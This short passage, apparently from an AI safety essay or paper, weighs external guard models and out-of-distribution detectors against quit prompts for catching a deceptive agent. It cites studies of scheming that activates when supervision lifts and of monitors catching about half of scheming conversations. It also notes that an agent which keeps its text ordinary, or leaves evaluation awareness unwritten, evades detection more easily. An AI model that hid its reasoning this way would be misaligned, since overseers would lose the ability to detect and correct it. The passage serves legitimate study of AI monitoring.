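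The objection is weaker against a trigger that runs outside the agent. A quit prompt relies on the agent to report a problem, but a guard model or an OOD detector can raise an alarm without the agent's cooperation. An agent trying to avoid notice could still keep its text ordinary. Plaut describes the move from supervised to unsupervised conditions as the shift that activates deceptive behavior, and a detector that reads only the conversation may detect no change then. Feng and colleagues' monitors caught about half of the scheming conversations, but in that test set the assistant's written reasoning showed that it knew it was being evaluated. An agent that didn't write this down would be harder to catch.
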